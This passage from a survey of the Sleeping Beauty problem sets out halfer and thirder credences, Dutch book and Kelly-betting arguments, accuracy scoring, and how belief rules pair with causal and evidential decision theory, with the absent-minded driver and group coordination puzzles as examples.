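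Bradley and Leitgeb say it is a small step from this case to Beauty's: replace the hallucination with dreamless sleep, and add amnesia so that she can't learn how the coin landed from a second offer. A thirder can object that the agent in Hallucination has two experiences however the coin lands, so counting experiences also gives a credence of 1/2, whereas Beauty wakes once on heads and twice on tails. Because she sleeps through Tuesday on heads, she knows when she is awake that it is not a heads Tuesday. If she should have given that possibility a probability of 1/4, along with heads Monday, tails Monday and tails Tuesday, then ruling it out leaves three equal possibilities and a credence of 1/3 in heads. Halfers will answer that she never gave it that probability, since on Sunday she knew that it was Sunday. Hallucination proves that a fair price of 1/3 is compatible with a credence of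 1/2, but not that Beauty's case is an example.

Yamada makes the same point about prices with dice. Suppose you bet on an even number and may double your stake afterwards if you win. The fair bet now pays 50p of profit for every £1 staked, since you will double your stake and make £1 if you win, and lose £1 if you lose. Even numbers are still only as likely as odd ones. Yamada adds that if Beauty were twice as confident of tails as of heads, and knew she would have twice as much at stake on tails, she should accept a profit of only 25p per £1 on tails. This assumes she counts the winnings from her other waking when she decides about this one, which a thirder who follows causal decision theory would not do.

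The blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* resists Hitchcock in another way. It holds that Beauty's betting odds match her credence, contrary to Bradley and Leitgeb, but argues that a halfer who is open to a Dutch book need not be irrational.

### One bet on Monday

Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Sleeping Beauty*, find Bradley and Leitgeb's criticism unconvincing, but they have serious worries of their own about Hitchcock's argument. They offer a new Dutch book argument for 1/3 that is meant to avoid those problems. Briggs describes its target as an agent who becomes more confident of heads on learning that it is Monday, as Lewis said she should.

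For example, a bookmaker could sell Beauty a ticket on Sunday that pays £12 if the coin lands tails. Her credence in tails is 1/2, so she will pay £6. On Monday the researchers tell her what day it is, and the bookmaker sells her a ticket that pays £12 if the coin lands heads. Her credence in heads is now 2/3, so she will pay £8. She has spent £14 and will get back £12.

Bradley and Leitgeb's reply to Hitchcock doesn't work for the Monday bet. Beauty makes this bet only once, whichever way the coin lands, and she knows it is Monday when she makes it. Neither the existence nor the size of the bet depends on the coin, so she has no reason to pay anything other than the price that matches her credence.

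It takes one more step to turn this into an argument for 1/3. Let h be Beauty's credence in heads when she wakes, and suppose she divides the rest equally between the two tails wakings. If she then learns that it is Monday and updates in the standard way, her credence in heads becomes

h / (h + (1 − h)/2) = 2h / (1 + h).

To be safe from the Monday bet, she needs this to equal 1/2, her credence on Sunday. Then 4h = 1 + h, so h = 1/3.

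Double halfers reject the standard update, so the Dutch book does not work against them. Briggs gives a rule that has this result. An agent should keep her credences about how the world goes separate from her uncertainty about where she is in it, and revise her credences about the world only when she rules out a whole way it might have gone. Beauty wakes on Monday whether the coin lands heads or tails, so learning that it is Monday rules out neither, and her credence in heads remains 1/2.

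Yamada defends the same answer with a story about secret prisons. A captive spends 50 weeks in Houston and 50 in Chicago. His captors wake him once in each Houston week. In each Chicago week they wake him once in prison No. 2 and once in prison No. 3, and they drug him so that he cannot keep track. On one waking, they tell him he is not in No. 3. Yamada says it would be silly for him to become more confident that he is in Houston, because he has not ruled out any of the 50 Chicago weeks. That seems right if his credence in Houston started at 1/2. But a thirder, counting wakings, would start it at 1/3, because he wakes 50 times in Houston and 100 times in Chicago, and would raise it to 1/2 when he learns that he isn't in No. 3. Yamada counts weeks, and the story gives no independent reason to prefer weeks to wakings.

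So Draper and Pust have a good argument against Lewis's version of the halfer view, but Hitchcock's attempt to refute every version is still disputed.

### Betting a share of one's wealth

These Dutch books all assume that Beauty will take any bet with a positive expected value. Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, thinks this is a mistake, because her bets come one after another and she cannot stake money she has already lost. For example, a coin toss that increases your wealth by 50 per cent on heads and reduces it by 40 per cent on tails gains you 5 per cent on average. But if you stake everything you have on each toss, one win and one loss leave you with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what you started with, and over many tosses you will almost certainly lose nearly all of it.

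Abramowitz's Beauty instead tries to make her wealth grow as fast as possible over many repetitions of the experiment. Gamblers know this as the Kelly criterion, after J. L. Kelly, who published it in 1956. A Beauty who maximised expected wealth, with even odds available on Sunday and at every waking, would stake everything on tails each time and end one experiment with either eight times her money or none. The Kelly criterion tells her not to bet on Sunday, when the odds give her no advantage. At each waking she stakes a fraction b of her wealth on tails. One run with heads and one with tails multiply her wealth by

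(1 − b)(1 + b)²,

which is largest when b = 1/3. Her wealth then grows by about 9 per cent per run.

Beauty stakes the same fraction b of her wealth on tails whether she thinks about runs or wakings. If she plans on Sunday, she gives heads a probability of 1/2, counts two bets if the coin lands tails, and maximises ½ log(1 − b) + log(1 + b). If she decides at a waking, she gives heads a probability of 1/3, counts one bet, and maximises ⅓ log(1 − b) + ⅔ log(1 + b). The second expression is two-thirds of the first, so both are largest at b = 1/3. An observer who saw her stake a third of her wealth on tails could not tell which probability she had used.

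Abramowitz then proves two theorems about a Beauty who accepts a bet only if that bet, considered by itself, would increase her long-run wealth. Such a thirder is safe from Dutch books. She accepts a Sunday bet only if the product of her wealth multipliers for heads and tails is above 1. She accepts a waking bet only if the heads multiplier times the square of the tails multiplier is above 1. Multiplying all of these products together gives her total multiplier on heads times her total multiplier on tails, so this also exceeds 1. At least one of the two totals is then above 1, so she cannot lose money on both heads and tails.

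The other theorem shows that a halfer who judges each waking bet at 1/2 can still lose money however the coin lands. Suppose she has £900. On Sunday she accepts a bet that doubles her wealth on tails and costs her slightly more than a third of it on heads. At each waking she accepts a bet that increases her wealth by half on heads and costs her slightly less than a third of it on tails. If the coin lands heads, she drops to just under £600 and then recovers to just under £900. If it lands tails, she rises to £1,800, then falls to about £1,200 after the first waking bet and about £800 after the second.

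The proofs are correct, but the second theorem applies only to a halfer who judges each waking bet as if it were the only one. A halfer who remembers that she will make the bet twice if the coin lands tails squares the tails multiplier. She then accepts the same bets as the thirder, so the first proof applies to her too. Hitchcock's argument also assumes that the halfer judges each bet in isolation. Bradley and Leitgeb rejected that assumption, and replacing expected value with long-run growth gives no new reason to accept it.

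Hitchcock's Dutch book is also less flawed than Abramowitz suggests. Someone who wants her wealth to grow will refuse to bet fixed sums on a fair coin at even odds, or very close to them, but the extra winnings she needs depend on how rich she is. A halfer with £1,000 who judges each bet separately would need about 10p more in winnings on the £10 bet and 23p more on the £15 bet. If the bookmaker adds 25p to each prize, she will take every bet and lose £4.75 however the coin lands.

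### Scoring her accuracy

If bets are a poor guide to what Beauty should believe, perhaps we can ask which credence would be most accurate. Kierland and Monton (2003) do this in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs* using the Brier score, the squared distance between a credence and the truth. Since Beauty may have the same credence twice in one run, we have to decide whether to add the two scores or average them.

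Suppose she has credence x in heads whenever she wakes. On heads she has one waking, with a loss of (1 − x)². On tails she has two, each with a loss of x². If we add up the losses over all her wakings, her expected total loss is

½(1 − x)² + ½(x² + x²) = ½(1 − x)² + x².

The slope of this expression is 3x − 1, so the loss is smallest when x = 1/3. If we take the average loss in each run, the two tails losses count as one, and her expected loss is

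½(1 − x)² + ½x².

The expected average loss has slope 2x − 1, so it is lowest at a credence of 1/2. The thirder's credence of 1/3 has a lower expected total loss than the halfer's 1/2 (1/3 versus 3/8) but a higher expected average loss (5/18 versus 1/4).

The accuracy argument has the same ambiguity as the betting arguments. Adding the losses from each awakening counts Beauty's error twice if the coin lands tails, just as Hitchcock's bookmaker collects from her twice. Someone who already believes that the betting price of 1/3 reflects the double stake rather than her credence can likewise attribute the accuracy result to the double counting.

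Kierland and Monton consider one argument for minimizing Beauty's total inaccuracy and another for minimizing her average inaccuracy. The first is that she should care about being wrong at every waking. The second is that she should care only about the opinion she holds now, and since she doesn't know which waking this is, the average is her best estimate of that opinion's inaccuracy. They find neither argument decisive and conclude that Beauty may reasonably adopt either goal, and so either credence.

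The case for averaging is weaker than they allow. To estimate how inaccurate her present opinion is, Beauty has to weight the heads loss by her present probability of heads. The average uses the halfer's answer, 1/2, as that weight. A thirder who cares only about her present opinion would use 1/3. Her expected loss for a credence x in heads would then be ⅓(1 − x)² + ⅔x², which is smallest at x = 1/3. An agent's current credence always minimises her expected loss under a proper scoring rule, so the rule cannot determine which credence she should start with.

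The gap between the two methods grows with the number of wakings. Briggs shows that, in general, Beauty minimises the total by multiplying the probability of each course of events by its number of wakings and then rescaling. If the researchers woke her nine times on tails, the total would be smallest at a credence of 1/10 in heads, while the average would still be smallest at 1/2. Briggs warns that the wrong measure could act like an improper scoring rule and give an agent a better score for credences her evidence doesn't support. Briggs thinks the agent's decision theory determines which measure is wrong.

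Kierland and Monton are less permissive when the second waking belongs to somebody else. Suppose God tosses a fair coin while Beauty sleeps and, if it lands tails, creates an exact duplicate of her on an exact duplicate of Earth. Adding the losses again gives a credence in heads of 1/3. But they think her credence should be 1/2, because an agent shouldn't make her own beliefs less accurate to improve the accuracy of other people's. They are also troubled that if God would create 999 duplicates on tails, a thirder's credence in heads would be 1/1001, since she might be any of 1,000 people on tails but only one on heads.

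They allow that she might have an ethical reason to adopt a credence of 1/3, though it would have no bearing on how likely heads is. Suppose that on Monday afternoon Beauty and any duplicate will each suffer pain in proportion to how inaccurate their credences are. If Beauty wants to minimize the pain in the world, then on Sunday she should hope to wake up with a credence of 1/3.

Beauty's calibration also depends on whether we count wakings or runs. In the original experiment, 1,000 runs would produce about 500 heads wakings and 1,000 tails wakings. A thirder gives heads a probability of 1/3 at each of these roughly 1,500 wakings, and the coin landed heads in about 500 of them, so she is calibrated if we count wakings. A halfer gives heads a probability of 1/2 in every run, and the coin lands heads in about 500 of the 1,000 runs, so she is calibrated if we count runs. Each is badly calibrated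 by the other's count, and we can't settle which count to use by collecting more data from the experiment.

### What does she learn by waking?

Thirders and halfers also disagree about how to describe Beauty's evidence. Yamada shows what difference this makes with a variation taken from Roger White. Someone rolls a die, and a device runs once if the number is odd and twice if it is even. Each run has probability c of producing a signal. At each signal, someone offers the agent a bet on an even number, then erases her memory of it. If c is 1, this is Sleeping Beauty with even in place of tails.

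Yamada takes the agent's evidence to be that she gets at least one offer. The probability of this is c if the number is odd and 1 − (1 − c)² if it is even, so her credence in even should be

(1 − (1 − c)²) / (c + 1 − (1 − c)²) = (2 − c) / (3 − c).

On this account, her credence that the number is even is 1/2 when c is 1, 0.6 when c is 1/2, and close to 2/3 when c is very small. Her fair price for a bet on even is 2/3 of the prize for every value of c, because on average she gets twice as many offers when the number is even. The price and the credence therefore nearly agree when offers are rare, and they differ most when an offer is certain.

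A thirder would instead say that the agent learns an offer is happening now, and that her credence should be 2/3 whatever the value of c, because there are twice as many such occasions when the number is even. Both sides calculate correctly but disagree about what she has learned. Cisewski, Kadane, Schervish and colleagues (2016), in *Sleeping Beauty's Credences*, likewise trace the whole dispute to different modelling assumptions, using only ordinary conditional probability and no special rules for self-locating beliefs. Their analysis explains how careful people reach different answers, but it doesn't establish which assumptions fit Beauty's situation. Milano, in *Bayesian Beauty*, also works within a standard Bayesian framework, and argues that the thirder satisfies the usual principles of rationality once the problem is correctly represented.

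Recent arguments focus on Beauty's evidence and on how beliefs should change over time. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, imagines that Beauty dreams. While she is dreaming, her credence in heads is 1/2. When the researchers wake her, she learns that they have woken her today. By principles that Lewis's followers accept, her credence in heads should then fall below 1/2, and with two further assumptions about her credences in the dream, it should fall to exactly 1/3. The argument doesn't rely on bets or scores. A halfer might ask, however, whether a Beauty who dreams has the same evidence as one who doesn't.

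In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz thinks the most plausible credence in heads for Beauty when she wakes is 1/2 if there are rational requirements linking an agent's beliefs at different times, and 1/3 if there are not. Ackermans replies that even an improved version of Schwarz's defence of Lewis fails. Schwarz also discusses Kenny Easwaran's question of how confident of heads Beauty should be on Wednesday, when the experiment is over. Most people would say 1/2, so a thirder has to explain why her credence goes from 1/2 to 1/3 and back. It is easier to explain why her betting price changes this way, since on Sunday and Wednesday she makes only one bet, however the coin lands.

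## Which belief rule goes with which decision rule?

The price Beauty should pay for a bet on heads depends on both her credence in heads and her decision rule. If the coin landed tails, she also faces the same bet at her other waking. She has the same information and reasons the same way both times, so her decisions are linked, meaning that she makes the same choice at each waking. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she ignores the other bet because nothing she does now affects it. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she counts it because buying the bet now is a sure sign that she also buys it at the other waking.

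### Four agents, three prices

Suppose that at each waking someone offers Beauty a ticket that costs £q and pays £1 if the coin landed heads. Let h be her credence in heads. Under CDT she values the ticket at

h(1 − q) − (1 − h)q = h − q,

so her fair price is h. Under EDT she expects to buy two losing tickets if the coin landed tails. Buying is then worth

h(1 − q) − (1 − h)2q,

which is zero when q = h / (2 − h). A halfer's fair price under EDT is therefore 1/3, and a thirder's is 1/5.

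On Sunday everyone agrees that heads has a probability of 1/2 and that Beauty will face the offer twice on tails. A plan to buy at every waking has an expected value of ½(1 − q) − ½ × 2q = ½(1 − 3q), so the best ex ante plan is to buy at any price below 1/3.

| Credence in heads | Decision theory | Fair price at each waking | Compared with the ex ante plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | CDT | 1/2 | too high |
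| 1/3 | CDT | 1/3 | the same |
| 1/2 | EDT | 1/3 | the same |
| 1/3 | EDT | 1/5 | too low |

If a ticket costs 40p, the halfer who follows CDT buys it and loses an average of 10p per run of the experiment. If it costs 25p, the thirder who follows EDT turns it down and misses an average gain of 12.5p.

The other two agents make the same bets as each other, although they disagree about the coin. The thirder who follows CDT considers tails twice as likely as heads, while the halfer who follows EDT counts the loss on tails twice. The thirder reports a credence of 1/3 in heads and acts on it, whereas the halfer reports 1/2 but acts as if the probability were 1/3.

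Briggs proves a general version of this result. An agent bets at what Briggs calls thirder odds if she accepts a bet whenever the sum of

(probability of a course of events) × (number of wakings in it) × (winnings per waking)

over all the possible courses of events is positive. Thirders who follow CDT and halfers who follow EDT both bet this way, provided that they choose alike at wakings they cannot tell apart and that accepting a bet is no evidence about the coin. Anyone who bets at thirder odds and updates in the standard way on what she learns about the world is safe from Dutch books. To prove this, Briggs compares her with an imaginary agent who bets only once in each course of events, for stakes scaled up by the expected number of wakings. Paul Teller had already shown that an agent of this kind is safe.

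The other two pairings are open to Dutch books. Hitchcock's works against halfers who follow CDT, and Briggs constructs one against thirders who follow EDT. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that wins £15 on heads and loses £15 on tails. At each waking she accepts a bet that loses £20 on heads and wins £5 on tails. This is equivalent to selling a £25 ticket on heads for £5, and 1/5 of the payout is her fair price. She expects the waking bets to be worth ⅓ × (−£20) + ⅔ × £10 = £0, so a few extra pence will persuade her to take them. She loses £5 whether the coin lands heads (15 − 20) or tails (−15 + 10).

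Briggs concludes that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers. It seems odd that a view about how to choose should affect how likely a coin is to have landed heads. Briggs admits that the argument mixes practical and epistemic rationality, but replies that the usual arguments for having probabilistic credences, including Dutch book arguments, also mix them. That is a fair reply to someone who already relies on Dutch books. Someone who thinks that credences should depend only on evidence can accept all of Briggs's proofs and conclude only that some pairs of belief rule and decision rule lead to better bets than others.

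### The absent-minded driver

Beauty's bets are simple because the result of one does not depend on whether she takes the other. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a case where an agent's choices do interact. Before setting off, a driver plans his journey home along a road with two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0) and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he drives past both, he spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and at the second he won't remember having passed the first.

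He cannot plan to drive past the first exit and take the second. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always drives on he gets 1. But he can do better by choosing at random. If he drives on with probability p each time, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². The plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is largest at p = 2/3, with a value of 4/3.

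Suppose he sets out with this plan and reaches an exit. He always passes the first exit but reaches the second only two-thirds of the time, so if he counts exits, as a thirder counts wakings, he gives the first a probability of 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 3/5. He now considers switching to a new p for this exit and any later one. If he is at the first exit, the new plan is worth 4p − 3p² as before. If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. His expected payoff is

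⅗(4p − 3p²) + ⅖(4 − 3p),

which is largest at p = 1/3. Switching from 2/3 to 1/3 seems to raise his prospects from 1.6 to 1.8. Yet he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit, and a driver who used p = 1/3 from the start would earn only 1 on average.

If he planned on 1/3, he would want to revise that too, because he would then be more confident of being at the first exit. The only p he would not want to revise is 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19, less than the 4/3 he could have had.

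Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that there is no paradox, although the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, report their main claim as being that at an exit he can decide only what he does there. He should therefore take it as given that he drives on with probability 2/3 at the other exit. Leaving the road now is worth

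⅗ × 0 + ⅖ × 4 = 8/5.

Driving on is worth 1 if he is at the second exit. If he is at the first, it is worth ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 4 = 2, since he will probably drive on again. The expected value of driving on is therefore

⅗ × 2 + ⅖ × 1 = 8/5.

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon his plan. With any other p, he would strictly prefer either to leave or to drive on.

Aumann, Hart and Perry's driver combines a thirder's belief with CDT. A halfer who follows CDT would not keep to the plan. He gives each complete journey its original probability and divides that equally among the exits on it, so he thinks he is at the first exit with probability 2/3. Leaving is worth 4/3 and driving on is worth 5/3, so he wants to drive on with probability 1. A halfer who follows EDT keeps to the plan. He expects to use the same probability p of driving on at every exit, and since he was certain to reach at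 least one, he learns nothing from seeing an exit about which journey he is on. He values p at 4p − 3p², as he did in the bar, and chooses 2/3.

The driver who wanted to switch to 1/3 was using neither theory consistently. He assumed that his new p would apply at a later exit, but he used his old p to calculate the chance that he had already passed an exit.

Combining CDT with a thirder's belief still has an odd result. The driver expects 4/3 in the bar but 8/5 at an exit, so at an exit he would turn down an offer of 4/3 to end the trip, though he thought that offer fair when he set out. Aumann, Hart and Perry observe in *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997) that absent-mindedness can change probabilities without any new information. The 8/5 is an average over exits, so it counts a journey twice if it reaches both. Only those journeys pay anything, which makes this average higher than the average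 over journeys.

Piccione and Rubinstein do not accept that the driver must treat his choice at the other exit as fixed. They ask what "mysterious psychic process" would convince him that he is changing his mind only once, when he will face identical circumstances later. An evidential decision theorist would ask much the same question. Whether or not the driver treats the other choice as fixed, he arrives back at 2/3 if he combines that assumption with the right beliefs.

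### When each choice counts separately

CDT works best when the agent's choices do not interact. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, calls a game additive if Beauty's actions do not change how often she wakes or what she knows when she wakes, and if the amount each action adds to her total payoff does not depend on her other actions. The usual bets on Beauty's coin are additive, but the driver's choices are not.

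Conitzer proves that a thirder who follows CDT always gets the best ex ante result in an additive game. In such a game, the total payoff is a sum of contributions, one from each possible waking. The ex ante calculation weights each contribution by the probability of the coin outcome that leads to that waking. A thirder who wakes divides her credence among the possible wakings in the same proportions, so the action that looks best to her on waking is also the one she would have planned.

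A halfer who follows CDT gives too little weight to the two wakings that follow tails. Suppose that at each waking Beauty can press Left, which pays 3 if the coin landed heads, or Right, which pays 2 if it landed tails. If she is a halfer who follows CDT, she values Left at 3/2 and Right at 1, so she presses Left and earns 3/2 on average. If she always pressed Right, she would earn 2 on average, because she would collect twice on tails.

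Following EDT would correct the halfer's choice here, but it can lead a thirder to choose wrongly. If Left pays 5 on heads, always pressing Left is worth 5/2 and always pressing Right is still worth 2. A thirder who follows EDT values Left at ⅓ × 5 = 5/3 and Right at ⅔ × 4 = 8/3, so she presses Right.

### Undisputed beliefs and a worse plan

James Shaw designed a game in which thirders seem to do badly. If a fair coin lands heads, Beauty wakes once. If it lands tails, she wakes on four days. Each time she wakes, she presses Left or Right. On heads, Left pays $400 and Right pays $200. On tails, pressing Left every day pays $100 and pressing Right every day pays $200. If she mixes the two on tails, she gets $200 if she pressed Left on Monday and $100 if she pressed Right. Always pressing Left pays $250 on average, and always pressing Right pays $200.

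A thirder gives heads a probability of 1/5, a tails Monday 1/5 and the other tails days 3/5. Suppose she follows CDT and is sure she presses the same button on all her other wakings. If that button is Left, pressing Left now is worth $160 and pressing Right is worth $180. If it is Right, pressing Left now is worth $180 and pressing Right is worth $200. Right is worth more in both cases, so she presses it every time and earns $200. Shaw argued that halfers get this game right and thirders get it wrong, whichever decision theory they follow.

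Conitzer replies with a game called Three Awakenings, which has no coin, so halfers and thirders have nothing to disagree about. Beauty wakes on three days and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. Suppose again that she is sure her other two choices match. Pressing Right now raises her payoff from $200 to $300 if both are Left, and from nothing to $100 if both are Right. Under CDT she therefore presses Right each time and ends up with $100, when she could have had $200 by always pressing Left.

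Every day is equally likely, and no change in her credence about the day would help. Her mistake, if she is making one, is treating her other choices as fixed. Under EDT she would compare three Lefts with three Rights and press Left. Shaw's game has the same weakness because it isn't additive. A thirder could do poorly there because she fails to coordinate with herself, so her poor result is weak evidence against her credence.

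### A Dutch book against evidential decision theory

Halfers who follow EDT bet well in the original experiment, but a small change to what Beauty sees can make them bet badly. In Michael Titelbaum's Technicolor Beauty, a friend rolls a die and leaves a piece of red or blue paper where she will see it. On an odd roll the paper is red on Monday and blue on Tuesday, and on an even roll the order is reversed. If Beauty sees red, she can rule out heads with an even roll, because she would then have woken only once and seen blue. Three equally likely combinations of coin and die remain, and only one includes heads, so the usual halfer rule makes her credence in heads 1/3, although the colour seems to have nothing to do with the coin. If she follows EDT and expects to bet the same way on seeing blue, her fair price for a bet on heads falls to 1/5.

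Briggs counts this instability as a point against the halfer's rule and, since that rule goes with EDT, as a weak reason to prefer CDT. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) gives a case where it leads to a sure loss. In this version, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. One fair coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. Another decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. Halfers and thirders can agree on her credences here. When she wakes in a white room, three of the four combinations of coin results are still possible and equally likely, and the second coin landed on "opposite" in two of them.

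Before the experiment, the bookmaker offers a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin lands on grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, he offers another that costs 24 and pays 33 if it landed on "opposite". If she takes every bet, her results are:

| Second coin | First bet | Later bets | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| Opposite | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |

The first bet is a good one under either theory. In a white room, an agent who follows CDT expects the second bet to pay ⅔ × 33 = 22, so she won't pay 24 for it. An agent who follows EDT reasons that white and black are perfectly symmetrical, so if she takes the bet here she would also take it in a black room. She expects to gain

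⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = 4,

and accepts. She does the same in a black room, and loses 2 however the coins land.

The second bet looks good to Beauty because a white room rules out a black Monday followed by a grey Tuesday, the only case in which betting in a black room loses money. So she counts the gains she would make in black rooms but not the losses. Briggs's proof does not cover this case, because it assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking.

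An evidential decision theorist could deny that her choice in a white room is evidence of what she would do in a black one. Conitzer answers that we can rule this out by adding details to the story, such as a brain scan before the experiment showing that the colour of a room makes no difference to how she decides. He also shows that the loss doesn't depend on amnesia, since two psychological twins who share a bank account, one waking in white rooms and the other in black, would accept the same bets.

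### What holds in general

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, state the general relation between plans and choices, building on earlier work by Oesterheld and Conitzer. They pair each decision theory with its own belief rule:

- Generalised thirding goes with CDT. The agent's probability of being at a particular decision point is the chance that her plan takes her there, divided by the number of times she can expect to face a decision that looks like this one.
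- Generalised double halving goes with EDT. Her probability for a whole course of events that includes such a decision is its chance under her plan, divided by the chance that she faces such a decision at least once.

A driver who plans to continue at each exit with probability p = 2/3 expects to see 5/3 exits on average, so generalised thirding gives probability 1 / (5/3) = 3/5 to his being at the first. He is certain to see at least one exit, so generalised double halving leaves his probabilities for the complete journeys as they were in the bar.

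A plan is an equilibrium if the agent has no reason to depart from it at any decision she might face. Tewolde and colleagues prove that every plan with the best ex ante value is an equilibrium under EDT with generalised double halving, and that every such equilibrium is also one under CDT with generalised thirding. Their version of EDT avoids Conitzer's Dutch book because it is defined so that the agent treats her choice as evidence only about choices she makes with exactly the same information. Her choice in a white room is therefore no evidence about what she does in a black one.

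The converses fail, as Three Awakenings illustrates. If Beauty may choose at random, her best plan is to press Right about 15 per cent of the time, which is worth about $221. Under CDT, she is indifferent between the buttons if she expects to follow that plan at her other wakings, so the plan is an equilibrium. But always pressing Right is also an equilibrium under CDT, and it earns only $100. Under EDT, she would switch from always pressing Right to the better plan.

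EDT also has bad equilibria. Suppose an agent chooses left or right on Monday and again on Tuesday. She always knows the day, but on Tuesday she has forgotten what she chose on Monday. She gets £2 for choosing right twice, £1 for choosing left twice and nothing otherwise. If she plans to choose left both times, changing her choice on one day would cost her £1, so she keeps to a plan worth half as much as the best one. Because she can tell the days apart, she does not consider changing both choices together, even under EDT.

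An agent who has found the best plan can therefore act on either pairing without being tempted to abandon the plan, but checking each choice separately may not lead her to it. Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding the best plan is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. By contrast, the equilibria under CDT are the plans at which small adjustments bring no immediate gain, so a computer can search for one by gradually improving a plan.

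These results matter for machines designed to forget. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) mentions an AI driving assistant that must judge how good a driver is without storing information about her, and AI agents that face a choice in the real world without knowing how they acted in a simulated test.

### Are good results evidence for a credence?

Conitzer tests the idea that leading to good decisions is a reason to hold a credence by adding a biased coin to Three Awakenings. The coin has a 99 per cent chance of landing heads, in which case Beauty plays the original game. If it lands tails, she also wakes three times, but gets $100 each time she presses Left and nothing for pressing Right. She wakes equally often either way, so nobody disputes that her credence in heads should be 0.99. Under CDT, still assuming that her other choices match, she presses Right every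 time and earns $99 on average.

Now suppose she has somehow reversed the probabilities and is 99 per cent confident of tails. She presses Left every time and earns

0.99 × $200 + 0.01 × $300 = $201.

Her credence is absurd, but it doubles her winnings because it keeps her from reasoning her way to the worse plan. Her expected winnings are higher even when we calculate them with the correct probabilities, unlike those of a gambler who overrates red at roulette and happens to win one spin.

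Good results are better evidence in additive games, where this failure of coordination cannot occur. Conitzer thinks his theorem gives thirders some support, but he does not claim that it settles the matter. The support depends on CDT, since a halfer who follows EDT does just as well in the original experiment. It also depends on assuming that Beauty's choices when she wakes should serve the plan she would have made on Sunday. A committed halfer could follow CDT, accept that her choices will not always match that plan, and keep her credence of 1/2.

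Conitzer considers whether the ambiguity would disappear if Beauty cared only about the present moment and got a piece of chocolate immediately after each good choice. Her choices at other wakings would no longer matter to her, so in an additive game her betting price would equal her credence under both CDT and EDT. A halfer would give half a piece of chocolate for the chance of a whole piece on heads, and a thirder would give a third. But we could not decide between them by adding up the chocolate each wins over the whole experiment, because neither cares about the total.

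## Why can a group with correct beliefs choose badly together?

Sleeping Beauty has to coordinate with herself at another waking, and philosophers disagree about what she should believe when she wakes. Several people with ordinary memories can face a similar coordination problem, even if they all want the same thing and nobody disputes their credences.

### One decider or nine

The online discussion *Has anyone solved Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* concerns a puzzle by the forum user Psy-Kosh. Ten people want to raise as much money as they can for a charity. They go into separate rooms, and a host tosses a fair coin. On heads, he makes one of them, chosen at random, a "decider". On tails, he makes nine of them deciders. He tells each person whether she is a decider but nothing about the others, and each decider then says "yea" or "nay". If they all say yea, the charity gets $1,000 on tails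 but $100 on heads. If they all say nay, it gets $700 either way. If they disagree, it gets nothing.

A plan to say yea is worth ½ × $1,000 + ½ × $100 = $550, so the group should agree beforehand to say nay. But suppose one of them then learns that she is a decider. The chance of this was 0.9 on tails and 0.1 on heads, so her credence in tails should rise to 0.9. If the deciders all say yea, she now expects the charity to get

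0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910.

That is more than $700, so it seems she should say yea. Every other decider can reason the same way, and if they all do, the charity loses an average of $150.

The decider's credence is correct. Nobody has lost any memories, so halfers and thirders have nothing to disagree about, and she would be right to bet her own money on tails at even odds. She is also right, given what she knows, to expect the charity to get $910 if all the deciders say yea. But the plan also applies when she is not a decider. Her credence in tails is then 0.1, and she expects a yea from the others to bring in only $190. She is a decider half the time, so the plan's expected value is the average of $910 and $190, which is $550.

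In 100 rounds of the game, about 50 would land tails, with nine deciders each, and about 50 would land heads, with one decider each. If every decider expects tails, about 450 of the 500, or nine in ten, are correct. But those 450 deciders settle only 50 rounds, so if everyone acts on that expectation, they choose correctly in only about half of the rounds.

One participant in the discussion imagines an outsider who opens one door and then makes the decision. If she finds a decider, she should say yea, for an expected $910. If she doesn't, she should say nay and get $700. This strategy is worth $805 on average, so learning whether a particular person is a decider is useful. In Psy-Kosh's game, though, only people with evidence of tails get to choose. There is always at least one such person, so the group learns nothing about the coin from the fact that a decider is choosing.

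Psy-Kosh was responding to a puzzle about copies that Eliezer Yudkowsky posed in 2009. The blogger Ape in the coat (2023), in *Anthropical Paradoxes are Paradoxes of Probability Theory*, quotes the original. A digit of pi that you don't know serves as the coin. On heads, someone creates 18 copies of you in green rooms and 2 in red rooms, and on tails, 2 in green rooms and 18 in red. He asks the copies in green rooms whether to give $1 to every copy in a green room and take $3 from every copy in a red one, and he does so only if they all say yes. You care about all the copies, and you wake in a green room. Your credence in heads should be 0.9, so you value a unanimous yes at

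0.9 × ($18 − $6) + 0.1 × ($2 − $54) = $5.60.

Before the experiment, you would have valued a policy of saying yes at ½ × $12 − ½ × $52 = −$20.

Yudkowsky argued that agents should therefore not update on being in a green room. Psy-Kosh pointed out that the same problem arises if twenty ordinary people draw marbles from a bucket that contains either 18 green marbles and 2 red ones or the reverse. If Yudkowsky's argument worked, someone who draws a green marble also shouldn't conclude that most of the marbles are probably green. The mistake is much more likely to be in how the agents use their credences.

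### Correcting the calculation

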